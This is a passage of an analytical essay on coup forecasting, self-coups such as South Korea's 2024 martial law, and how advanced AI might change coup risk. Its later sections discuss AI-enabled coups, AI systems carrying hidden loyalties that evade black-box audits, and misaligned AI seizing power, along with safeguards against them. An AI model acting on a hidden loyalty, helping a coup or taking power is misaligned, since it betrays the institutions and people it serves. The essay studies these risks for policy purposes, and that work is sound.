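None of these systems estimates disposition and ability separately. Ward and Beger came closest, by forecasting successful and failed coups with separate models. This made their forecasts of attempts slightly less accurate than those of a model trained directly on all attempts. They kept the separate models because these also let them estimate the chance that an attempt would fail, which they put at about two in three for Russia in 2017.

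Success and failure aren't the same as ability and disposition, so the comparison doesn't settle the question. A selection model like Powell's would be a better test, and Ward and Beger considered one. They decided that about 300 attempts were too few to estimate a second equation and still hold back enough cases for testing. They also left out the army's size, budget and rival forces, the variables researchers most often use to measure ability, because the figures had too many gaps.

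Other forecasters deliberately combine disposition and ability. The study behind *Replication Data for: Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival* merges indicators of the military's willingness and ability into a single estimate of risk. The LSE students conclude that the strongest predictors capture both. Combining them is an advantage for predicting attempts, since a warning sign is useful whether it reflects disposition or ability.

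A ruler choosing between higher army pay and a presidential guard needs to know whether the risk of a coup comes from soldiers' disposition to attempt one or their ability to carry one out, and a ranking of countries by risk doesn't show this. No forecaster has yet published a test of whether a model that separates the two would rank countries better.

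## Do the models apply to leaders who seize power from office?

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the legislature. Data built on Powell and Thyne's definition record no coup attempt in South Korea that year, because the definition requires someone to try to unseat the chief executive, and Yoon was the chief executive. The plotter's decision rule still works for a leader in his position if some of its inputs are changed. The standard coup data are much less useful, and the distinction between attempt and success no longer holds when a leader takes power gradually.

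### Counting self-coups

Powell and Thyne excluded 52 self-coups from their list of coup attempts. One of their examples is Khaled el-Azm, who became Syria's premier in 1962 after a vote of confidence, dissolved parliament and ruled by decree. The constitution allowed those steps but not his later attempt to take further powers, which they also excluded because it came from the leader himself. Their test of success, holding power for seven days, wouldn't suit such cases, since a leader can fail to shut down parliament and still be in office a week later.

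Excluding self-coups makes sense in a study of why leaders fall. But a year with a self-coup and no ordinary coup then counts as a year without a coup, so the model associates that year's conditions with lower coup risk.

In January 2021 the *Washington Post* reported an estimate of 148 self-coup attempts since 1946, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. A modeller also needs the country and date of each event, which Goldsmith's *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024) gives for 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. The closeness of the two totals depends on Goldsmith's criteria, which excluded another 90 candidates that didn't fully meet them. Slightly looser criteria would have included many of these.

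Other counts of self-coups differ a lot. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, recoded the Cline Center's register and found only 31. In *Asia Times*, Chin and Wright, two of the researchers behind Colpus, count 46 by democratically elected leaders alone. If they and the *Washington Post* used the same rules, the total for democracies rose from 38 to 46 in four years, about four times the earlier rate. Different coding probably explains part of the increase.

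Baturo and Tolstrup's *Incumbent takeovers* (2023) has the broadest scope. They merged 11 datasets with their own coding to record leaders who expanded their power in democracies and autocracies, whether by closing parliament or evading a term limit.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | 1951–2021 | Self-coups | 31 |
| Goldsmith | 1950–2022 | Self-coups | 147 |
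| Chin and Wright, in Asia Times | 1945–2024 | Self-coups by elected leaders | 46 |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | 1918–2019 | Sudden and gradual takeovers | 495 |

### Sudden and gradual seizures of power

Pion-Berlin and colleagues define a self-coup as an event in which a chief executive coercively interferes with another branch of government, or shuts it down, to keep or expand power. In what the political scientist Nancy Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, leaders weaken the checks on them more gradually, and many of the steps are legal. For example, a governing party might pass laws that give the president more authority, or the president might call a referendum to elect an assembly that will rewrite the constitution.

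Coders separate self-coups from other extensions of power mainly by legality. Chin and Wright leave out Bolivia's President Evo Morales, who got longer term limits in 2017, because the legislature and the courts approved the change. A leader who controls the courts can do lawfully what other leaders can do only by force, so the leaders with the most control over the courts are the least likely to appear in a list of self-coups.

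### Disposition in office

An officer who doesn't attempt a coup usually keeps his career, but a leader who obeys the rules may lose office at the next election or because of a term limit, and may then face prosecutors without the protection of office. These risks lower the value of obeying the rules, so the leader will accept a lower chance of success when deciding whether to seize power.

Take 1 as the value of ruling without checks and 0 as the value of a failed self-coup, which probably ends in prison. A self-coup with a chance of success p is then worth p, and the leader goes ahead when p is greater than the value of obeying the rules. Suppose that winning the next election is worth 0.8, since an elected leader still has to deal with a legislature and courts. If w is the chance of winning and r is the value of life after office, obeying the rules is worth

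0.8w + r(1 − w).

The numbers below are invented.

| Leader's position | w | r | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, no legal trouble | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| Likely to lose, no legal trouble | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| Popular, faces prosecution | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Likely to lose, faces prosecution | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| Barred by a term limit, faces prosecution | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

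Likely defeat and fear of prosecution each lower the threshold by 0.12 on their own. Together they lower it by 0.48, because prosecution matters most to a leader who is about to lose office. A statistical model that added the two effects separately would not capture this interaction.

Gretchen Helmke, whose work Pion-Berlin and colleagues discuss, argues that self-coups become more likely when the stakes are high and the president can't make a deal with congress, or wrongly believes that a deal is impossible. A president whose party is in the minority and who can't build a coalition has the strongest incentive to attempt one.

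Researchers can identify the potential plotter of a self-coup in advance, which they can't do for an ordinary coup. Only the leader can carry out a self-coup, and the leader's poll ratings, legal troubles and term limit are often public. A term limit might supply the variable that selection models of coups lack, one that affects whether an attempt happens but not whether it succeeds. It takes effect on a known date, which changes what the leader wants. But it may also affect success, since allies may start to desert a president who is about to leave.

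### Ability in office

A colonel has to persuade soldiers to break the chain of command, whereas a president gives orders from the top of it, so soldiers who are unsure what to do will probably obey him. But a president usually has no troops of his own and needs others to enforce an order that courts and legislators will call illegal. Pion-Berlin and colleagues conclude that whether a self-coup succeeds depends on military backing, and they fault Helmke for leaving soldiers out. In her account, the president's main risk is that the other branches retaliate through a court ruling or impeachment, but neither has much effect if the army ignores it.

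I would put less weight on the military than they do. Singh's work suggests that soldiers back whoever they expect to win. If so, their support is partly a result of the leader's other strengths, such as a loyal party or a friendly public.

A president with a compliant majority can get most of what he wants through legislation, so he has little reason to attempt a self-coup. Presidents who do attempt one disproportionately lack a majority, so they start with less ability, which may partly explain why they fail so often. In the data of Pion-Berlin and colleagues, two of seven self-coups in presidential democracies succeeded, against 18 of 21 in dictatorships. If the type of regime made no difference, a gap that large would turn up only about 1 percent of the time. Dictators also have weaker legislatures and courts to overcome.

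Their definition of failure complicates the comparison. They count a self-coup as failed when others quickly rebuff it and the president has to give up power. A leader who backs down but stays in office doesn't fit neatly as either a success or a failure.

### Do older democracies become safer?

In *Which Democracies Will Last?*, Svolik (2014) asked whether the risk of breakdown falls once a democracy reaches a certain age. He used a change-point model, which lets the yearly risk shift to a new level at an age estimated from the data, and fitted it to breakdowns by military coup and by incumbent takeover. He found a large and lasting drop in the risk of coups but no such drop in the risk of takeovers.

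*The hunt for stable democracy* (2014), a summary for general readers, reports 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Of these, 55 were military coups, 27 were executive takeovers, six happened in civil wars and two in popular uprisings. The yearly risk to a democracy starts at about 1 in 33 and falls to 1 in 200 after roughly two decades. If held constant for twenty years, the first rate would end about 46 percent of democracies and the second about 10 percent.

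The two kinds of breakdown also threaten different countries. Coups are most likely in former military dictatorships, while takeovers are most likely in new democracies with rich natural resources or a presidential constitution. Both are more likely in poor or stagnating economies.

The drop in coup risk could come from sorting, as with the coup trap. If some democracies were always fragile, coups would remove them early and leave the sturdy ones, so the risk would fall even if no democracy became safer. But sorting should also lower the risk of takeovers, and Svolik found no fall there. He had only half as many takeovers as coups, though, so he could have missed a modest fall.

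Debate continues over how much to worry about such takeovers. *Why Democracies Survive* argues, using evidence from 1920 to 2019, that wealth and competition between parties protect democracies even from determined demagogues. This is compatible with Svolik's result. An old democracy may be no safer from its own leader than a young one with the same income, but still be fairly safe because it is rich.

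### When nobody can date the attempt

The two-equation models require a moment when someone attempts to take power and an outcome that follows, and executive aggrandizement has neither. Suppose a president needs five measures to escape all checks, and each has a 90 percent chance of getting through. The chance that all five get through the first time is 59 percent. But a president who loses a vote or a court case can usually try again, unlike most generals whose coups fail. With two tries at each measure, the chance of getting all five through rises to about 95 percent.

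A failed step also does the leader little harm, so the leader can accept poor odds. An early step can make later ones easier, for example by putting allies on the court that will rule on them. Ability then comes partly from earlier attempts, whereas in a selection model it exists before the attempt and helps decide the outcome.

A coder could record this president as making five successful attempts, one attempt that began with the first measure, or one that succeeded with the last. If he has passed three of the five measures, it isn't clear whether he has succeeded, failed or is still trying. Baturo and Tolstrup deal with this by estimating the year each takeover began and how long it lasted. They count 495 events by 279 leaders, an average of nearly two each.

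Failed takeovers are harder to record. A bill that the president's own party quietly drops leaves little trace, so a list of takeovers tends to contain the ones that worked. Other failures end up in coup datasets instead. In 2012 Egypt's President Mohamed Morsi gave himself broad powers by decree and replaced key generals and judges, and in July 2013 the army removed him. Coup datasets record his removal as a successful coup. As Svolik points out, we'll never know whether Morsi would have allowed competitive elections at the end of his term, so nobody can say whether the army interrupted a takeover.

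Hern and Jacob's *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?* identifies 105 elections between 1995 and 2024 in which a leader who was eroding democracy, or that leader's party, sought another term. The incumbents lost 30 of them. They lost 41 percent of the elections in countries that were still democracies and 16 percent in autocracies. We would expect this if each step in eroding democracy makes the next one easier, but the autocracies may have had weaker oppositions from the start.

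### South Korea, December 2024

Yoon's attempt was sudden, and a political scientist quoted in OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025) called it a "textbook example" of a self-coup. His opponents controlled the National Assembly after a landslide in the 2024 election. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, lists pressure from the opposition among the triggers, along with investigations into his wife and conspiracy theories about election fraud. The investigations were a real threat, and by November 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court had upheld her four-year prison sentence for corruption.

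Yoon announced martial law on television at 10:27 p.m. The decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put the media under military control, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*. Elite units moved to occupy key institutions. Within hours, lawmakers pushed past heavily armed soldiers and police and voted to overturn the decree, and the cabinet lifted it.

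Yoon's ability was weakest in the legislature, which he needed to silence before it could vote. The soldiers deployed as he ordered, but unarmed politicians got past them, which doesn't usually happen when troops are prepared to shoot. Either nobody ordered the soldiers to use that much force or they were unwilling to. Yoon hadn't prepared his own government either. He called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly beforehand, and several testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that nine others heard too late or not at all.

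After Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, his party gave him some protection by boycotting the first impeachment vote, which failed, according to Lee and Yang in *South Korea shook a presidential power grab*. A second vote on 14 December 2024 suspended him, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025.

The criminal cases are still going. As of early December 2026 they stood as follows:

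- **Rebellion.** A court sentenced Yoon to life in prison on 19 February 2026. He has appealed, prosecutors are asking for the death penalty, and the appeals court is due to rule on 26 January 2027.
- **Obstruction and the cabinet.** In July the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence, as ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports. It is final. The charges included using his security service to resist arrest.
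- **Drones.** He is appealing a 30-year sentence over military drone operations against North Korea in October 2024, according to UA.News' *Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*.

On 19 November the Supreme Court called the martial law declaration unconstitutional and illegal, but in the same ruling it overturned former prime minister Han Duck-soo's 15-year sentence and sent his case back to the appeals court. The lower court had treated Han's proposal to convene the cabinet as help for the plot, but the majority disagreed. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* reports that one of the majority's reasons was that a cabinet meeting could not have constrained Yoon, who went on television as soon as enough ministers had arrived.

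Yoon's failure fits high disposition and too little ability, but it doesn't show that he knowingly accepted bad odds. He may have expected the soldiers to hold the National Assembly building. The outcome would be the same whether he had a low threshold for acting or misjudged p, his probability of success.

Structural risk models would have given little warning of South Korea's martial law decree. The country has been a democracy since 1987, well past the age at which Svolik's estimates show coup risk falling. *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration* notes that almost nobody foresaw the decree. An opposition lawmaker warned of it in August 2024, but most people dismissed the warning as partisan talk.

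### Peru in 1992

President Alberto Fujimori of Peru also faced a congress that his opponents controlled. In April 1992 he dissolved it and curbed the courts with the support of the armed forces, and he kept power for another eight years. President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala tried something similar in 1993, but the military and the economic elite rebuffed him, and he soon lost office.

All three presidents wanted to be rid of a legislature that obstructed them, and the one with firm military support, Fujimori, succeeded. These three cases can't show that the army's support was decisive, because Fujimori was also popular, and an insurgency and an economic collapse had made many Peruvians impatient with congress.

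The order of events may also have mattered. Fujimori shut Peru's congress before it could organise a response. In Seoul the National Assembly managed to meet and vote against the decree, so every soldier and minister learned at the same moment that it had lost its legal force and that others would probably stop obeying it.

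## Would advanced AI change ability, disposition or both?

If the forces President Yoon sent to South Korea's National Assembly in December 2024 had been machines that obeyed only him, lawmakers might not have got past them. Researchers use the term "AI-enabled coup" for a seizure of power in which a person or small group relies on advanced AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that such a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

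Advanced AI here means AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. It would outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyber offence, and it could control robots that replace soldiers.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. A leader could escape this dependence by replacing them with AI systems loyal only to him. Davidson and colleagues don't expect this by default, because many people will press for systems that obey the law. But a head of state has a legitimate claim to give orders, and it is hard to specify what a machine should do when an order conflicts with the law. In one of their scenarios, an army that feels threatened by a rival power buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which takes priority.

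An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while working for someone else, most likely the head of the company that built it. Today such a scheme would need the help of employees, who might report it. An executive whose AI systems did the company's technical work would need fewer employees, so fewer people could report the scheme.

A few executives or officials might have AI that nobody else could use, which would give them better plans, cyber tools and propaganda than the people trying to stop them.

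All three developments mainly affect ability. They raise p, the plotter's chance of success, by removing people who could refuse, report or resist. None of them gives the plotter a new reason to want power.

Davidson and colleagues point out that a plotter wouldn't need to control a whole army. About 150 soldiers overthrew Gabon's president in the 1960s, 60 overthrew Dahomey's in 1967, and ten carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. In each case, though, the rest of the army didn't stop the plotters. Having machines do the work of Ghana's ten soldiers would have changed little, and machines would matter much more if they replaced the rest of the army.

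*Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a post on Duck of Minerva, made a similar argument nine years earlier. It argues that a leader doesn't have to pay off autonomous weapons, so he can use them to intimidate his supporters instead of buying their loyalty. The post also raises the objection that leaders would still need large bureaucracies to stay in power. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to replace many of the bureaucrats too, so their conclusion depends on automation reaching well beyond the army.

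### Twenty accomplices or three

Suppose a plot needs every accomplice to do his part, and each does so with probability 0.9, independently of the others. With 20 accomplices, the chance that all of them comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. With three equally loyal accomplices, it is 0.9³, or about 73 percent, which is about six times as high.

The independence assumption is doubtful. If Singh is right that soldiers join whichever side they expect to win, their choices will tend to be correlated. Suppose that half the time the coup looks likely to succeed and each accomplice complies with probability 0.99, and half the time it looks likely to fail and each complies with probability 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but a plot with 20 accomplices now holds together about 42 percent of the time, and a plot with three about 75 percent. Needing fewer people still helps, but the smaller plot is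 less than twice as likely to hold together.

The calculation also assumes that one refusal ruins the plot. An accomplice who loses his nerve and stays at home may do it little harm, while one who goes to the police can end it.

Copies of one AI system are the extreme case of correlated choices. If every copy receives the same order and reacts in the same way, a thousand copies are as likely to all comply as a single copy is to comply. If that chance is 90 percent for one copy, it is also 90 percent for all thousand. This helps a plotter whose machines obey him, because he doesn't have to worry that one of them will refuse. But a rule against unlawful orders, if it works, also stops every copy.

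### Odds, prizes and penalties

In the plotter's decision rule, an attempt is worthwhile when the probability of success, p, exceeds C / (B + C), where B is the gain from success and C is the loss from failure. The table uses invented numbers to show how AI could lead someone to act by changing different parts of the rule.

| Situation | B | C | p | Threshold | Value of attempting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
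| Before AI | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| AI improves the odds | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.75 | +0.2 |
| AI triples the prize | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | +0.6 |
| Failure costs a third as much | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.50 | +0.2 |
| A rival may seize power first | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.50 | +0.4 |

When AI improves the odds, the plotter attempts a coup although his motives are the same as before.

AI could increase the rewards of a successful coup by making power last longer and reach further. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a coup leader could replace even his closest allies with AI systems and stay in power indefinitely. If he led the country with the most advanced AI, he might also come to dominate other countries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly claims that countries or companies could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent dominance.

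The size of this prize is speculative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. If opponents could still remove the new ruler after a few years, B would be much closer to what past coup leaders won.

The usurper might also lose power to his own AI systems. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter argues that anyone who attempts such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their makers didn't intend, to seize power. If this had a one-in-three chance of happening and would leave the usurper no better off than before, a prize of 3 would be worth only 2. With C = 3, his threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. A plotter who didn't believe the warning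 would ignore this risk.

The effect on C is less clear. An executive who abandoned a secret scheme before anyone noticed might lose nothing, but a colonel with tanks in the street can't expect that. However, company heads and presidents already have wealth and position. They should want good odds before risking either, by the same reasoning that made elite officers look choosier than combat officers.

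A company head who expects rivals to catch up within months may also attempt a coup at worse odds, like an officer about to be transferred. If he expects his lead to grow, he has reason to wait. A brief lead is therefore more dangerous in one respect than a long one, although it also gives him less time to prepare.

### Fear, upheaval and opportunism

A larger prize or milder consequences for failure count as a change in disposition because both set the threshold for attempting a coup. The plotter's character, however, may be unchanged. AI might also change what people want, for example by persuading officers that elected governments are illegitimate or by making leaders more attached to power once they have it. None of the works discussed here measures such an effect.

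The last row of the table lies between these cases. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, a commenter suggests that people who fear the other side will seize power start to want more of it themselves. If a rival's success would leave you worse off, doing nothing is less attractive, so B rises and C falls. You become more willing to take power, even if you enjoy it no more than before. The commenter also warns that leaders might respond to the risk of an AI-enabled coup by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. Another reply points out that only one person or a tight group can win such a contest, so your chance of winning is tiny. That should put some people off, but presidents and company heads may have reason to rate their own chances higher.

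AI could also affect motives by disrupting society. Davidson and colleagues expect job losses, polarising disputes and international tension, and they cite research that links upheaval to coups and to democratic backsliding, the gradual removal of checks on a leader. They also compare AI revenue to oil revenue, because a government funded by taxes from AI companies would depend less on its citizens and so have less reason to keep them content. Svolik's finding that takeovers by elected leaders are more likely in new democracies with rich natural resources is consistent with this.

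If AI made economies grow faster, the risk of coup attempts might instead fall. Gassebner and colleagues found fewer attempts after years of higher growth, but their growth figures don't describe an economy in which output rises while many people lose their jobs.

Davidson and colleagues think many would-be usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. Suppose ten people could attempt an AI-enabled coup. One would act on a 30 percent chance of success, and the other nine would need 70 percent. If AI gives them all an 80 percent chance, all ten would act. If safeguards cut the chance to 50 percent, only one would. The safeguards would prevent nine of the ten attempts without changing what anybody wants.

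How well limiting ability works depends on how many people are like the one and how many are like the nine, which nobody knows. The argument for limiting it therefore rests partly on an assumption about disposition.

### Watching the officers

AI can also protect a ruler from his own officers. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky summarises an argument he made with the security researcher Bruce Schneier in 2026. Dictators have usually had to choose between capable subordinates, who might overthrow them, and mediocre ones, who govern badly. AI lets them avoid this choice by monitoring subordinates more closely or replacing them.

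Monitoring mainly reduces officers' ability to plot. If an undiscovered coup would succeed 80 percent of the time, and a monitoring system uncovers half of all plots beforehand, the plotters' overall chance falls to 40 percent. An officer who would join only with at least a 75 percent chance of success would then stay loyal. The same technology could make a self-coup easier for the president. Researchers who counted only attempts to unseat a leader might miss this and conclude that AI had made politics safer.

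Gunitsky's best example of monitoring is China's Zero Trust system, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Its success doesn't show that AI can find coup plotters, because a conspiracy of four generals, unlike embezzlement, may leave no financial records. Officials pressed for the system's removal, and local governments began rolling it back in 2019, which suggests that rulers can't easily monitor people they still depend on.

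Any detection system also makes mistakes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes a calibration dilemma, in which a ruler who sets the system to flag people readily will punish the innocent, while one who sets it cautiously will miss real threats. It gives China as an example of a government that swings between the two.

The problem is worse when real plotters are rare. Suppose 20 of an army's 10,000 officers are plotting:

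| Setting | Plotters flagged | Loyal officers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: flags 90% of plotters and 2% of others | 18 | about 200 | 8% |
| Cautious: flags 50% of plotters and 0.2% of others | 10 | about 20 | 33% |

Under the sensitive setting, about 200 loyal officers come under suspicion. If one in ten of them turned against the ruler as a result, he would have caught 18 plotters and created 20 new ones. So surveillance can lower officers' ability while strengthening their disposition, as purges can.

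Some evidence suggests that a system of this kind can backfire. *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, a University of Georgia summary of the calibration research, reports that broad AI monitoring flagged enormous parts of a population as possible risks and produced widespread unrest. It also claims that surveillance gets much of its power from people's belief that the system sees everything. People who learn its limits can evade it with coded language or small changes of habit.

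Fear also makes the data less reliable. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study that tested AI censorship on Chinese data. The AI was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, because frightened people hide what they think. Its accuracy dropped further during crises, and more data did not easily fix the problem.

That study concerned citizens' messages, but officers have similar reasons to hide their views. If the result carries over, software trained on what officers say would be worst at recognising disloyalty in the most repressive regimes. Software trained on records of officers' movements and money might be less affected, since those records are harder to fake.

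Most of the other evidence also concerns the public. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* reports that facial recognition and movement tracking have made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes a 2026 preprint that argues that AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices, cuts their cost and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. If large crowds help officers coordinate, AI that reduces protests could also reduce coups.

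Democracy Digest reports an analysis by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, who found that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 years since. They link the change to digital tools, which dictators use against mass protest. But AI surveillance was not yet common for many of the years since 2000, so AI can't explain much of the increase.

Surveillance also leaves enforcement to people. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because a regime's henchmen can still shirk, disobey or defect. For example, a ruler who knows that a brigade commander is disloyal still needs someone willing to arrest him.

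### Engineers as the new palace guard

Replacing officials and soldiers with AI would seem to solve that problem. Russia's digital development minister has said AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will run half of federal government operations within two years. Gunitsky also quotes the head of the Russian broadcaster RT, who was pleased that some of her presenters are AI-generated because they need no salary and can't be arrested. They also can't interrupt a broadcast with an anti-war sign, as a human employee did after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

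But engineers have to build and maintain these systems, and the ruler can't judge their work. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' guard. They could decide which warnings reach the ruler, or delay an alert by a few hours while a rival acted against him. Automation would then lower the ability of thousands of officers to stage a coup and raise that of a few engineers, who would need very few accomplices.

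Russia has already tried to keep such people content. When computer specialists began leaving after February 2022, the government deferred their military service, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. Like paying soldiers well, these benefits act on disposition. Russia offered them to the whole profession because it couldn't know which engineers it would need.

Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI themselves, so they will rent it. Gunitsky compares this to hiring foreign guards, who have no local base of support and no relatives in rival factions. Bahrain staffs its police mostly with Pakistanis, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American contractor's company half a billion dollars to form a foreign battalion. The Emirates will similarly depend on OpenAI and Oracle to operate their new data centre.

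A supplier's home government can interfere, though. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. A ruler who rented those models for his security would have lost them without warning. Renting AI could protect a ruler from his officers while giving a foreign government power over him. A plot that relied on rented AI would also fail one of Luttwak's preconditions for a coup, that no foreign power could thwart it.

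### Machines that refuse, and rival suppliers

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to train systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. If this worked, it would replace the soldier's conscience with a rule that every copy of a system applies. It would lower p even for plotters who had taken control of large numbers of machines.

Lawfulness, however, is often disputed during a coup. A president who declares martial law says that the constitution allows it. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to remove Yoon, but a machine guarding the National Assembly would have had to decide within minutes whether to obey him. Davidson and colleagues admit that a system trained on the letter of the law could accept a loophole that human soldiers would reject as absurd. They also don't want AI to defer entirely to a committee or a court, since the committee could then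 stage a coup itself.

Their other proposals put people back into the chain of command. Different officers could command separate groups of machines, or large operations could require approval from several people. The plotter would again need many accomplices, so by the earlier calculation his chance might fall from 73 percent towards 12 percent.

They also want armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers. Suppose an attempt would work only if the plotter controlled most of the machines, and he has a 20 percent chance of corrupting any one supplier. If one company supplies every machine, his chance is 20 percent. If three independent companies each supply a third, he needs at least two of them, and his chance is

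3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 0.10.

The benefit disappears if all three companies build on the same AI model, because a hidden loyalty in that model could then affect every machine. Davidson and colleagues therefore ask for different AI developers as well as different manufacturers.

Having several suppliers of robots resembles counterbalancing, but De Bruin's evidence suggests that rival forces stop coups because their members resist, partly to keep their own positions. A robot has no position to keep, so it would resist a coup only if its designers had built it to or a human commander told it to. If rival robots fought each other, the coup could turn into a war, as it can with rival armies.

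Contract terms are another of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues expected them to be useful because governments can't change them on their own, and a dispute in the United States tested this. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender* reports that Anthropic restricted the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on any lawful use. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" and removed its products from national security systems. It also bought AI from Google, OpenAI and the makers of Grok.

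The government couldn't rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could stop buying from Anthropic. Having several suppliers makes it harder for one company to take over an army, but it also makes it easier for the army to avoid a company whose rules it dislikes. Laws that bound every supplier would avoid this conflict, but such laws don't seem to be standard yet. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* reports that public-sector AI systems almost never come with safeguards switched on by default.

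### What systems in late 2026 can do

The argument depends on AI that can replace soldiers, which armies don't have yet. SOFREP's *Pentagon Bets $15B on Artificial Intelligence to Outthink Adversaries* describes Maven, an AI targeting system that reportedly processed 1,000 targets on the first day of American strikes on Iran in 2026, under human oversight. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform is meant to serve more than 3 million people but is mostly an assistant for staff. Such tools speed up an army's work without removing the people who could refuse an order.

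The evidence on hidden loyalty comes from the laboratory. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small language models to covertly favour one politician. Black-box testing mostly missed the loyalty, though inspecting the training data worked better. The loyalty applied only in narrow circumstances, so these models were far from pursuing someone's interests flexibly inside an institution.

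AI has come closest to meeting the argument's assumptions in cyber offence. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, has strong offensive cyber abilities. *How Should We Update on AI-Enabled Coups Post-Mythos*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such models shrink the "minimum viable coalition" needed for targeted political disruption, because attackers need less time and expertise.

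To seize power, a group that shut down a ministry's computers would still need soldiers and officials to accept its orders. The shutdown might help plotters who already had support in the army, by confusing the government for a few hours.

The post also predicts that competitors' models, and eventually freely available ones, will match Mythos. If they do, more people will be able to attempt an attack, but none will have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear most. Defenders will have similar tools. Wider access could therefore increase the number of attempts while lowering the chance that any one succeeds.

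| Premise | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outperforms the best experts in fields useful for seizing power | Partly met, most clearly in cyber offence |
| AI can replace soldiers | Not met |
| AI can replace officials | Announced as a goal in the Emirates and discussed in Russia |
| Hidden loyalties can escape testing | Shown in small experimental models |
| One group has far stronger AI than everyone else | Possible for short periods, but rivals tend to catch up |

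The premises could change at different speeds. An army needs years to replace its soldiers with robots, while a government can restrict access to a model in a day, as the American order of June 2026 showed.

### Actors and countries outside the data

Nobody can estimate the effect of AI from past coups, because none of them depended on it. The decision rule in models fitted to past coups still applies fairly well to future ones, since it covers anyone who compares a gamble with the status quo, but the estimated coefficients are much less likely to apply.

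Some of the most important actors would not appear in the data. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, a company head who used his own machines to overthrow a government would probably not count as a coup plotter, because he holds no position inside the state. They also exclude self-coups, which leaves out the head of state. Of the three kinds of people Davidson and colleagues worry about most, only military officials clearly fit the standard definition.

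The variables would also lose their meaning. Powell treats high spending per soldier as a sign that soldiers are content. If an army replaced nine-tenths of its soldiers with robots and kept the same budget, spending per soldier would rise tenfold. The model would then predict fewer attempts, although the army might be far easier for one person to control. His mechanisation index would also rise tenfold if the number of armoured vehicles stayed the same.

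The baseline risk in established democracies is also hard to estimate because they have had so few coup attempts. Ulfelder once put the yearly chance of an attempt in the United States at 0.15 percent, and Ward and Beger put it at 2 percent. If AI raised the score in a probit model by 0.5, a figure invented for illustration, the first estimate would rise to about 0.7 percent and the second to about 6 percent. Without a better estimate of the baseline, even a perfect estimate of AI's effect would leave the risk very uncertain.

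Svolik's work on takeovers by incumbents is a better guide to democracies than the coup data, because he found no lasting fall in the risk as democracies age. But his cases, like the coup data, come from a time when leaders needed people to carry out their orders.

The effect of AI also depends on which countries' armies adopt it. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that military AI depends on strong institutions and that armies which adopt it will tend to become more institutionalised. If so, the countries with the most experience of coups will be slow to automate their armies, and the first to automate will be stable states, about which we can learn little from coup data. An institution strong enough to run such systems may also be better at preventing their misuse, unless automation removes the people who made it strong.

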